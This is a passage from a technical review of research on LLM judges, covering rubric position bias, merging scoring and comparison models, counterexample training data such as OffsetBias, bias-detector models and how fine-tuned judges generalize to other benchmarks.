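The pairwise prompts include the rubric's criterion but omit its descriptions of the scores. This may affect position bias, because the judge has less guidance. Kim and colleagues tested whether the judge's comparisons were transitive, meaning that if B beats A and C beats B, then C beats A. They were in 97.6% of cases for the smaller Prometheus 2, compared with 87.1% for Mistral-Instruct-7B. Kim and colleagues also tested whether repeated scores agreed. None of these tests swaps the answers, so they don't measure how sensitive the judge is to order.

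### Merging a scoring model with a comparing model

The obvious way to teach a model both tasks is to train it on both datasets at once. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one to score and one to compare, and then merged their weights, the learned numbers inside each model. In the simplest version, each merged weight is a weighted average:

*θ*<sub>final</sub> = *α* × *θ*<sub>d</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *θ*<sub>p</sub>

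Here *θ*<sub>d</sub> and *θ*<sub>p</sub> are the weights of the direct-scoring and pairwise models. With *α* = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The single merged model takes no more compute to run than either of the original two.

The paper names DARE-Linear as its final method, a variant that randomly drops some of the changes training made to the base model and scales up the rest before merging. The published settings for the smaller judge list plain averaging instead, but the two methods performed almost the same.

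The table gives averages over three scoring benchmarks, as correlation with GPT-4, and three comparison benchmarks, as accuracy against human preferences.

| Training | 7B, scoring | 7B, comparing | 8x7B, scoring | 8x7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparison data only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
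| Two models, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training on both datasets together made scoring worse than training on scoring data alone, while merging improved it at both model sizes. For comparisons, merging clearly helped the larger judge, but the smaller one gained less than half a point over joint training and scored lower on HHH (74.7% against 80.1%).

The scoring figure for the smaller merged judge may be slightly too high. For FLASK, this comparison uses a correlation of 0.659, while the paper's main results give 0.617. The lower value would reduce the average to 0.610, still the best in its column.

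The researchers tested whether averaging any two models might help by smoothing out their individual errors. They merged two scoring models trained with different random seeds, and did the same with two comparing models. Neither merger beat a single model, so the benefit seems to depend on combining the two tasks. Nobody has explained why merging the weights works better than mixing the data. When the researchers varied *α*, scoring was best at 0.5 and comparing was best at 0.3, so each task benefited from the other model.

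### Scoring answers separately creates ties

Scoring answers one at a time rules out order bias, but two answers often get the same score, especially on a scale with only five points.

When a judge gives two answers the same score, the scores don't provide a preference label. In the 2023 tests on human preferences, Kim and colleagues had Prometheus sample new scores for both answers until one scored higher. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 4 with probability 70% and a 5 with probability 30%, and gives the other a 4 with probability 80% and a 5 with probability 20%. The first round then ends in a tie 62% of the time. If the judge keeps sampling until the tie breaks, the first answer wins 63% of the time. This produces a winner for every pair, but when the answers are close, the winner depends partly on chance.

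Prometheus 2 can judge the same pair of answers by scoring each separately or by comparing them. The table shows its accuracy against human preferences for each method, with separate scoring first. A tie between the separate scores counts as an error.

| Judge | HHH | MT-Bench | Auto-J test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 74.2 / 74.7 | 63.2 / 70.8 | 68.1 / 75.1 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 81.5 / 85.5 | 61.7 / 72.0 | 66.5 / 80.0 |
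| Auto-J, 13B | 46.6 / 75.6 | 48.1 / 69.1 | 47.4 / 76.6 |
| GPT-4 | 83.7 / 91.0 | 68.0 / 79.9 | 54.3 / 83.1 |

Every judge was more accurate when it compared the answers directly than when it scored each one separately. Kim and colleagues take Prometheus 2's smaller accuracy gaps as a sign of consistency between the two formats, but similar accuracies don't show that the formats agree on individual pairs. On HHH, the smaller Prometheus 2 judge's accuracies are half a point apart, yet its two formats could in principle give different verdicts on about half of the pairs. Tied scores probably cause much of GPT-4's large drop on the Auto-J set. Prometheus 2 may tie less often because its training data used all five scores equally.

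### Order bias inside the rubric

Direct scoring rules out bias from the order of the answers, but the prompt still contains an ordered list of score descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats this list as a multiple-choice question in which a judge may favour an option because of its position. Kim and colleagues' 2023 statement that direct scoring leaves no room for position bias does not account for this possibility.

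A judge that often picks the last line of an ordinary rubric may be biased toward that position, or it may be scoring good answers. To separate the two, the researchers listed the five score descriptions in ten orders, five rotations of 1 to 5 and five of 5 to 1. Each description kept its number and appeared in every position twice, so a judge unaffected by position would choose each one 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the answers.

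They tested six general-purpose models on 2,816 items from four datasets, using Prometheus's prompt format. The table shows how often each model chose the first and last places on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings.

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
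| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B the last on all four datasets. A finer scale doesn't help, as Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled with a nine-level rubric, and most of the judges were least biased with three or five levels.

If an evaluator uses the same order for every answer, the bias only partly cancels when scores are compared, because it is strongest when the judge is unsure. Across the six models, replacing a fixed order with the average over ten orders changed which of four answers ranked first on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may just be broken ties, since averaging ten scores separates answers that had the same whole-number score.

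The most reliable remedy is to score each answer under several orders and average the results. Compared with ten readings in a fixed order, this significantly improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 judge-dataset combinations, mostly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten orders, and five gave 87%, while reading the same order ten times gave only 8%.

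Changing the prompt did less. Telling the model to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the rubric as prose made the bias worse. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria can also bias the scores. A criterion's place in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests, and in the worst case moved the average by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria improved agreement with humans in half of the combinations.

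These models weren't trained specifically as judges, so the results don't measure how biased Prometheus is. Its prompt template always lists the scores from 1 to 5, so Prometheus never trains on other orders. A developer could shuffle the list for each training sample without relabeling it, because the right score doesn't depend on where its description appears. This would apply the idea of swap augmentation to rubrics, and it seems well worth testing.

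A judge's scores can also depend on which numbers the scale assigns to good and poor answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the Prometheus team, tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the new scores back and compared them with the originals. Because judges don't always repeat their own scores, the researchers measured how far this agreement fell below the agreement between two identical runs. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its score 90% of the time but matched it only 65% of the time after the reversal, a deficit of 25 percentage points. GPT-5.4's deficit was 4 points. The deficit exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

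This reversal may combine two biases. For at least one benchmark, the researchers assigned the descriptions to different numbers. If the numbers stayed in their usual order, the best description also moved from one end of the list to the other, so a preference for one end of the list would produce the same result as a preference for high numbers. Averaging the scores from both directions, as the researchers recommend, should reduce either bias.

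Prometheus always labels its reference answer as deserving a 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test that varies the reference answer's score from 1 to 5. It also varies the order of the rubric and the symbols used for the scores.

### Newer judges with rubrics

Judges still show position bias when they compare two answers on a named criterion. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measured this bias separately for each criterion. Averaged over judges, consistency across the two answer orders was between 62% and 66% for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, compared with 70% for overall quality. For relevance, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders on 17.9% of pairs, and whichever came second on 2.9%. This may be because two answers can differ clearly in overall quality but hardly at all on one criterion, which would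 give position more influence on the verdict.

Prometheus needs a person to supply the rubric, but newer systems often write one for each question. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) alternate between training one 8-billion-parameter model to write rubrics and training another to compare two answers using them. The judge earns a reward for choosing the answer marked as better in the preference data, and the rubric writer earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that answer.

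Training a rubric writer this way does not directly discourage bias. If the preference data favour long answers, a rubric that includes thoroughness as a criterion earns more reward. Xu and colleagues handle position bias separately, by shuffling the order of the answers during training, and report that this greatly reduces it. When they train a policy, they still have the judge compare each new answer with a baseline in both orders, and the answer earns half a point for each win.

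Good rubrics may also reduce the need to train the judge. *CDRRM* (2026) trains only a rubric writer and passes its rubrics to an 8-billion-parameter judge that has had no further training. That judge scored 85.8, slightly above the 85.2 of BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a fine-tuned judge of the same size. Prometheus's base model, Llama-2-Chat, couldn't use a rubric as well without training, so the value of fine-tuning probably depends on how capable the base model is.

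The same paper compares older judges on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark meant to test resistance to superficial cues such as length. The best rubric-based judge, R3-Qwen3-8B, scored 71.9, while BR-RM-Qwen-8B, which is not in the rubric-based group, scored 76.1. The best model that outputs only a number scored 54.3. These scores don't measure each bias separately, but they don't suggest that a rubric protects a judge better than other kinds of written reasoning do.

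## Can training examples also remove biases toward style, length and other surface features?

Swapping the order of two answers leaves their text unchanged, so the better answer stays better and a script can adjust the label. Length, tone and formatting are harder because they are part of the answer itself. To teach a judge that longer isn't better, a developer needs a pair in which the longer answer is worse. Someone has to write that answer, and the developer has to be sure it is worse.

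One way to make such training examples is to rewrite an existing answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a prompt for GPT-4o to lengthen only the rejected answer by about half, using redundant phrases and restated points but no new facts. If GPT-4o follows the prompt, the original label should still be correct, because padding shouldn't improve an answer.

Training examples for other features are riskier because the answer meant to be worse may be the better one. For the training data in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, GPT-4o had to write worse answers with attractive features. In one example, the user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the good answer offered a civil debate. GPT-4o's supposedly worse answer was a neatly formatted, useful guide to debating, which was actually better. A second check by GPT-4o caught this case and removed 11.9% of all generated examples.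 Two human annotators then looked at 100 of the remaining examples. The answer meant to be better was better in 96, but only 87 contained the intended feature.

A developer can also change an answer's quality and reverse its label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) does this for judges that score single answers. In its example, the original answer gives the illegal instructions a user asked for, and the new answer refuses. But a refusal usually also differs in length and tone, so a judge could still learn from those features.

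### How OffsetBias builds its counterexamples

Park, Jwa and colleagues made an early attempt at such training data in 2024 with *OffsetBias*. They looked for patterns in the mistakes of several judges and kept a pattern if most models also failed on new examples of it. This gave them six biases:

- **Length:** preferring longer answers.
- **Concreteness:** trusting answers with citations, numbers or technical terms.
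- **Empty reference:** preferring an invented summary when the user forgot to include the text, instead of a reply that asks for it.
- **Content continuation:** preferring an answer that continues the user's text over one that does the task.
- **Nested instruction:** preferring an answer to a question inside the user's text over one that follows the main instruction.
- **Familiar knowledge:** preferring a well-known fact or saying over what the user asked for.

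*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classifies the last one as an error, because the judge misjudges the answer's quality instead of reacting to an irrelevant feature. JudgeLM's "knowledge bias" would also count as an error.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. They then asked for errors instead, in two ways:

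1. **Off-topic answers.** GPT-4 turns the question into a similar one with a different right answer, and answers the new question. GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset supplies the answer to the original question. GPT-4's answer tends to be more detailed, but it is off-topic.
2. **Erroneous answers.** GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes a plausible answer with a particular kind of mistake, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. One example is a convincing description of the kookaburra as a bird native to Korea. The good answer comes from an existing dataset.

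GPT-4 then checked that the new question really was different, or that the erroneous answer really was wrong. Finally, the researchers discarded every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. The filtering removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504.

The difficulty filter could also increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 4 of 100 pairs have the wrong label. Good judges will disagree with those labels, so the pairs look difficult and the filter keeps them. If it removes 60 correctly labelled pairs, the share of wrong labels rises from 4% to 10%.

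The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 268,000 ordinary preference samples, one with the new pairs added and one without. Both were also trained on order-swapped copies. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives consistency averaged over three benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
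| EvalBiasBench, their own bias test | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 44.8 | 63.7 | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| MT-Bench, human verdicts | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 64.9 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 85.9 |

These gains are large given that the new pairs make up only 3% of the training data. But EvalBiasBench has just 80 pairs, and the benefit varied by bias. On length, the ordinary data raised accuracy from 23.5% to 76.5%, and the new pairs added 8.8 points. On empty references, the ordinary data lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 34.6%, and the new pairs raised it to 92.3%.

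Part of the gain on LLMBar comes from building the training pairs in a similar way to the test pairs. The off-topic method adapts the one used to build LLMBar's GPTInst subset, where training on the new pairs raised accuracy from 73.4% to 91.8%. On another subset, GPTOut, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

Consistency rose by 9.5 points, although none of the new pairs targets position bias. On MT-Bench, consistency fell from 88.4% to 80.7% when the researchers left out the erroneous answers, a much larger effect than the order-swapped copies had. Like reference answers, these pairs may reduce position bias by helping the judge recognize the better answer.

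GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer in 88% of the pairs, while the good answers came from various other sources. The researchers suggest that the judge may have improved partly by learning to reject GPT-4's style. They also warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend using it only alongside other preference data.

### When the attractive answer is always the worse one

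Later reward models, which are judges that output only a number, were often trained on collections that included OffsetBias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them and three prompted models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length or jargon. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of cases and the wordier one in 60.1%. Their verdicts conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs.

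But people also tend to prefer structured answers. In a sample of the reward models' training data, human annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The reward models' choices differed from people's on about 15% of the structure pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. A developer who labels every list as worse than the same content in prose would therefore train the judge away from human preferences.

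Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled worse. The average gap between how often models and people chose that answer fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the gap, as they do in delta bias.

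*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* compares OffsetBias with newer data covering 12 biases, including length, confident wording, flattery and position. Its main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add a biasing feature. That share was 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B without judge training, 31.6% for JudgeLM-7B and 42.4% for the smaller Prometheus 2. When the added feature was length, 51.2% of Prometheus 2's correct verdicts became wrong, even though its training answers had similar lengths at every score.

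The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge in three ways. The newer data contained one biased pair for every four ordinary ones. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, feature added | Right verdicts lost | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| With OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 |
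| With the 12-bias data | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |

The 12-bias data nearly halved the loss compared with ordinary pairs under the same training method. The comparison with OffsetBias is less controlled, because the OffsetBias judge had only supervised fine-tuning while the other two also had reinforcement learning. The new data slightly lowered accuracy on all four general benchmarks, including JudgeBench. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, accuracy on RMB, one of the four, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

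In the last row, the judge was also 5.3 points more accurate with the added feature than without it, which is a warning sign because an unbiased judge should do about equally well in both cases. The worse answer has the feature in most of the tests, so the judge may have learned to count the feature against an answer. The main measure would miss this opposite bias because it only counts right verdicts that become wrong. Another possible cause is that the rewritten pairs were easier, since the researchers kept only those on which Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label.

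Swap augmentation avoids this problem because every answer appears in both positions. A developer could do something similar for length by padding the worse answer in one copy of a pair and the better answer in the other, so that length no longer predicts the label. This only works if the gap in quality is large enough that the better answer is still better when padded.

### Training a second model to spot biased verdicts

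Developers often can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-4o. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, leave the judge unchanged and train a second model, the detector, to check its verdicts:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the question, the answers, the verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased.
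3. If so, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

For training, Yang and colleagues paired each original item with an altered version. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right on the original and wrong on the altered version. A teacher model generated explanations of whether each verdict was biased, and the researchers kept about 1,670 with the right conclusion.

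The table shows how they built the items and how much the 8-billion-parameter detector helped, in percentage points. The gains are averages over eight judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Bias | Original item | Altered version | Gain in accuracy | Gain in "consistency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | A right and a wrong worked solution in maths | Right solution cut to its final answer | 37.2 | 26.2 |
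| Position | Two chatbot answers | Answers swapped | – | 7.2 |
| Bandwagon | Two chatbot answers | Adds that 90% of people prefer the worse one | 9.9 | 4.1 |
| Sentiment | A multiple-choice science question | Right option sounds sad, wrong ones cheerful | 8.5 | 5.9 |

These figures average to the paper's headline gains of 18.5 points in accuracy and 10.9 in consistency. Without verbosity, the average gains would be 9.2 and 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues count a judge as consistent only if it is right on both versions, so for position their consistency measure is consistent accuracy.

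Some of the gain on verbosity may come from help with the maths. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the altered items rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it was right on both versions only 44.0% of the time, so it was right on at most 52% of the originals. Removing a preference for long answers should raise a judge's accuracy only to about its level on the originals. The detector may have solved the problems itself and included the answers in its analysis.

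The written analysis seems to matter. The researchers also trained a detector that only output a label, then tested it on items where the longer answer was always right. Its accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that it had learned to treat every choice of a longer answer as biased. The detector that wrote an analysis stayed accurate on these items.

With the detector, Llama-3.1-70B beat the better of two fine-tuned judges, a Skywork model of the same size, by an average of 17.2 points. Most of this gap came from verbosity and sentiment, and the scores on position were almost equal, at 61.4% and 60.6%. The other fine-tuned judge, the larger Prometheus 2, was right on only 1.4% of the bandwagon items. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on items built the same way as the test items.

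The gains are smaller on less familiar material. On factual questions with a verbosity bias, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 71.2% to 79.6%. On versions of LLMBar and JudgeBench with verbosity or bandwagon bias, it added only 1 to 2 points on average, while a 14-billion-parameter detector added 5 to 11.

All of these tests involve biases included in the detector's training. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested three that were not: made-up citations, confident wording and professional formatting. It compared the detector with self-critique, in which the judge reviews its own verdict for a named bias and then decides again. Each cell shows results for the judge alone, with the 8-billion-parameter detector and with self-critique. The first three columns show accuracy and the last shows consistency across answer orders,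 all in percent.

| Judge | Citations | Confidence | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 / 81.2 / 84.4 | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 97.6 / 95.0 / 98.4 | 87.4 / 82.0 / 91.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2 / 77.6 / 82.4 | 92.4 / 91.4 / 96.2 | 95.2 / 94.0 / 97.2 | 80.0 / 76.2 / 78.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 / 61.8 / 65.6 | 92.8 / 91.6 / 96.2 | 91.2 / 88.6 / 95.6 | 83.7 / 60.4 / 87.8 |

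The detector made accuracy worse in five of the nine combinations of judge and new bias, and Yin and colleagues conclude that it doesn't generalize reliably. That seems fair, but the losses were at most 2.6 points, and the detector helped all three judges with citations. The drop in position consistency is more worrying, because position was one of the biases the detector was trained on.

Self-critique beat the detector in every cell of this table and needs no training. Against made-up citations, a warning in the judge's prompt worked even better, raising Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.6%. However, these citations always support the wrong answer in this test, so a judge that discounted every citation would also score well.

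### Does training against one bias change another?

Few experiments train a judge against one bias and then measure the others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, although their models answer two-option exam questions instead of comparing chatbot answers. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on questions that included a claim that most people choose a particular option. The claim was right half the time, so it gave no information about the answer.

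A right answer earns 1. The model earns an extra *γ*₁ if it is right when the claim is wrong, and loses *γ*₁ if it follows a wrong claim. It loses *γ*₂ if it rejects a right one. A model that doesn't know the answer therefore earns on average:

- (1 − *γ*₁) / 2 by always following the claim
- (1 + *γ*₁ − *γ*₂) / 2 by always opposing it

Opposing the claim earns a higher reward unless *γ*₂ is at least twice *γ*₁, so these rewards can still encourage a bias against the claim even though the claim is uninformative.

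The table shows percent accuracy on new subjects before and after training. In rows two to four, the added text favours the wrong option.

| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 84.3 → 85.1 | 77.0 → 84.4 |
| Majority claim (used in training) | 68.3 → 78.4 | 70.1 → 83.3 |
| Appeal to authority | 70.4 → 80.5 | 73.1 → 75.6 |
| Irrelevant information | 70.8 → 77.1 | 45.9 → 85.0 |
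| Right option first | 79.5 → 88.7 | 93.2 → 90.4 |
| Right option second | 59.1 → 56.8 | 47.7 → 40.9 |

The smaller model gives better evidence of transfer. Its accuracy rose by 10 points on appeals to authority but hardly changed on unaltered questions. The larger model improved less on appeals to authority than on unaltered questions, so general improvement could explain that gain. Its large gain on irrelevant information is also doubtful, because the untrained model's scores on that test are almost identical in the validation and test results, even though the two use different questions.

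Position bias got worse. The gap in accuracy between cases where the correct option came first and cases where it came second grew from 20 to 32 points for the smaller model and from 46 to 50 for the larger one.

Wang and colleagues also trained the larger model only on questions where the majority claim was wrong, much as the attractive answer is always the worse one in OffsetBias pairs. The share of answers that stayed the same when a wrong claim was added rose from 63.6% to 84.2%. But when the claim was right, it fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, so the model had partly learned to oppose majority claims.

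*BiasFreeBench* (2025) includes a related experiment on social biases in models' answers. Training with DPO on gender bias alone worked about as well as training on all the bias types, while supervised fine-tuning generalized best when it covered all of them. It is unclear whether this would hold for judges.

Training against one bias can also make another worse. Using the *OffsetBias* data to improve an existing reward model raised its accuracy on the length items of EvalBiasBench from 41.2% to 82.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the familiar-knowledge items from 91.7% to 58.3%. There were only 24 verdicts on familiar knowledge, but the drop is large enough that a developer should retest a judge on every bias that matters, including position, after training it against any one of them.

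## Does the debiasing hold on other benchmarks and prompt formats?

Training on swapped answers teaches a judge to treat the two orders alike only on the pairs in its training set. In use, the judge will see other questions and prompts, and answers from other models. It may pick the better answer less often, or change its verdict more often when the answers are swapped. Most published tests on unfamiliar material measure only how often the judge picks the better answer.

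### JudgeLM outside its own validation set

Zhu and colleagues tested JudgeLM on several outside benchmarks without training it further. PandaLM's test set, the benchmark most like JudgeLM's usual task, has 999 pairs of answers with human verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| PandaLM, 7B | 59.26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.96% |
| GPT-4 | 66.47% |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 65.07% |
| JudgeLM, 13B | 68.97% |
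| JudgeLM, 33B | 75.18% |

About 49% of these items fall into categories that don't occur in JudgeLM's validation set, such as business, summarizing and emotion. Zhu and colleagues count these items as out of distribution because the training set has the same categories as the validation set. The items may be less new than their labels suggest. "Fact-QA" counts as a new category, but one of JudgeLM's own sample questions gives a short text about a band and asks how many albums the band would have made. The paper also doesn't report agreement for the new categories alone, which would have tested generalization more directly.

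The GPT-4 figure comes from the PandaLM paper. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.8% for a later version of GPT-4 on the PandaLM test. The largest JudgeLM beats the earlier figure by 9 points but only matches the later version. The same study measured 68.2% for the smallest JudgeLM and 69.0% for PandaLM's own judge, which scored 59% in another paper. Since one judge's score can vary that much between papers, differences of a few points between judges from different papers mean little.

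ToxicChat tests whether a judge can flag toxic content in conversations between users and chatbots. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 60.30, close to GPT-4's 60.92 and the 61.41 of OpenAI's moderation tool. The published precision and recall imply that only about one item in eight is toxic, so JudgeLM's accuracy of 89.7% is not much higher than the roughly 87% a judge would get by never flagging anything.

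JudgeLM also handled two other format changes fairly well. When it graded answers to questions about images, using only the text and a reference, the largest model agreed with human raters 91.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4 without examples and 95.6% for GPT-4 with seven examples. When the same JudgeLM ranked three answers in one prompt, its ranking matched the one from pairwise comparisons on 93.5% of questions. These were JudgeLM's own validation questions, so only the format was new.

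The result on RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 78.5% for the 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM, compared with 72.5% for Prometheus 2 at the same size. But JudgeLM scored only 56.1% on hard chat pairs, where guessing would give 50%, compared with 92.2% on ordinary chat. They say only that their set-up followed the one used for GPT-3.5 and the Prometheus models.

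*FairJudge* lists the same judge at 46.6% on RewardBench, 32 points lower. Some of the difference may come from ties. The precision and recall in *FairJudge*'s table are consistent with a judge that picked a winner in about three quarters of the pairs and was right in about 62% of those. Giving half a point for each remaining pair would raise the score only to about 59%, so something else must also differ, perhaps the prompt. I wouldn't rely on either figure until someone repeats the test with a published prompt.

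The results from these outside tests don't include how often JudgeLM changes its verdict when the answer order is swapped, and all of its consistency figures come from its own validation set. The good results on PandaLM's test set therefore support the claim that JudgeLM's accuracy carries over to other data, but they don't show how much position bias it has there.

### Four judges on each other's test sets

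Huang and colleagues ran a broader check, testing each of four released judges on the others' data while changing the prompts as little as possible. The first three columns below show percent agreement with the correct verdicts. The last shows the correlation with the intended scores on Prometheus's test set with familiar rubrics.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
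|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13B, comparing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – |
| Prometheus, 13B, scoring separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a judge's performance collapses outside the format it was trained on. The clearest case is Prometheus, which was trained only to score single answers. When asked to compare two answers, it was right on less than a quarter of JudgeLM's pairs. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score was taken as its choice, it was right on more than half. Much of the failure therefore came from the format, and a developer can avoid that part by using the judge in the format it was trained on.

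The fall is smaller when the judge keeps doing pairwise comparison. JudgeLM's score fell from 82% to 45%, but Auto-J's test is hard for every model, and JudgeLM still did slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. The gap between JudgeLM and GPT-4 is a fairer measure. It was 2 points on JudgeLM's own test, 8 on PandaLM's, 12 on Auto-J's and 18 on MT-Bench, where JudgeLM scored 48.7% and GPT-4 66.9%. MT-Bench has multi-turn conversations, and all four judges had trained on single turns.

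The gap on JudgeLM's own test probably overstates JudgeLM's performance, since JudgeLM learned to reproduce labels from an earlier GPT-4. Fine-tuned judges can do well on outside data, as Auto-J did when it beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. The rankings of general-purpose judges also change between benchmarks. When Norman and colleagues compared 21 of them in 2026, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on all three benchmarks.

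The results on LLMBar are more worrying. LLMBar has one ordinary set of answer pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the wrong answer looks better on the surface, for example because it is more fluent or longer. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Set of pairs | JudgeLM, 7B | PandaLM, 7B | Auto-J, 13B | Prometheus, 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
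| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

On most of the adversarial sets, the fine-tuned judges did far worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so unless they called many ties, they must have preferred the attractive wrong answer. JudgeLM's three techniques don't target that preference, so this isn't a failure of swap augmentation. But a developer can't assume that a judge with little position bias is also resistant to other biases.

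Huang and colleagues didn't test the judges' base models on LLMBar, so their results don't show that fine-tuning caused the problem. In the *OffsetBias* experiments, training on ordinary preference data made Llama-3-8B much better at the adversarial pairs.

### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues argue that these results arise because fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, which assigns familiar kinds of input to one of a few labels and loses the general ability to follow instructions. If they are right, adding order-swapped copies of training examples would make the classifier's judgments consistent across answer orders only for inputs like those in its training set.

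To test the idea, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna-7B, trained to write its verdict as text. The second was Vicuna-7B with a new output layer that produces only a label or a number. The third was DeBERTa, an older type of language model about 20 times smaller, with the same kind of output layer.

| Training and test data | Vicuna, writes text | Vicuna, outputs a label | DeBERTa, outputs a label |
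|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.44% | 82.16% | 81.30% |
| PandaLM | 72.37% | 70.87% | 72.27% |
| Auto-J | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus, familiar rubrics | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 |

The tiny DeBERTa nearly matched Vicuna on every dataset except Auto-J's, where many prompts were probably too long for it. The three models also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that all three had fitted the same patterns in the labels.

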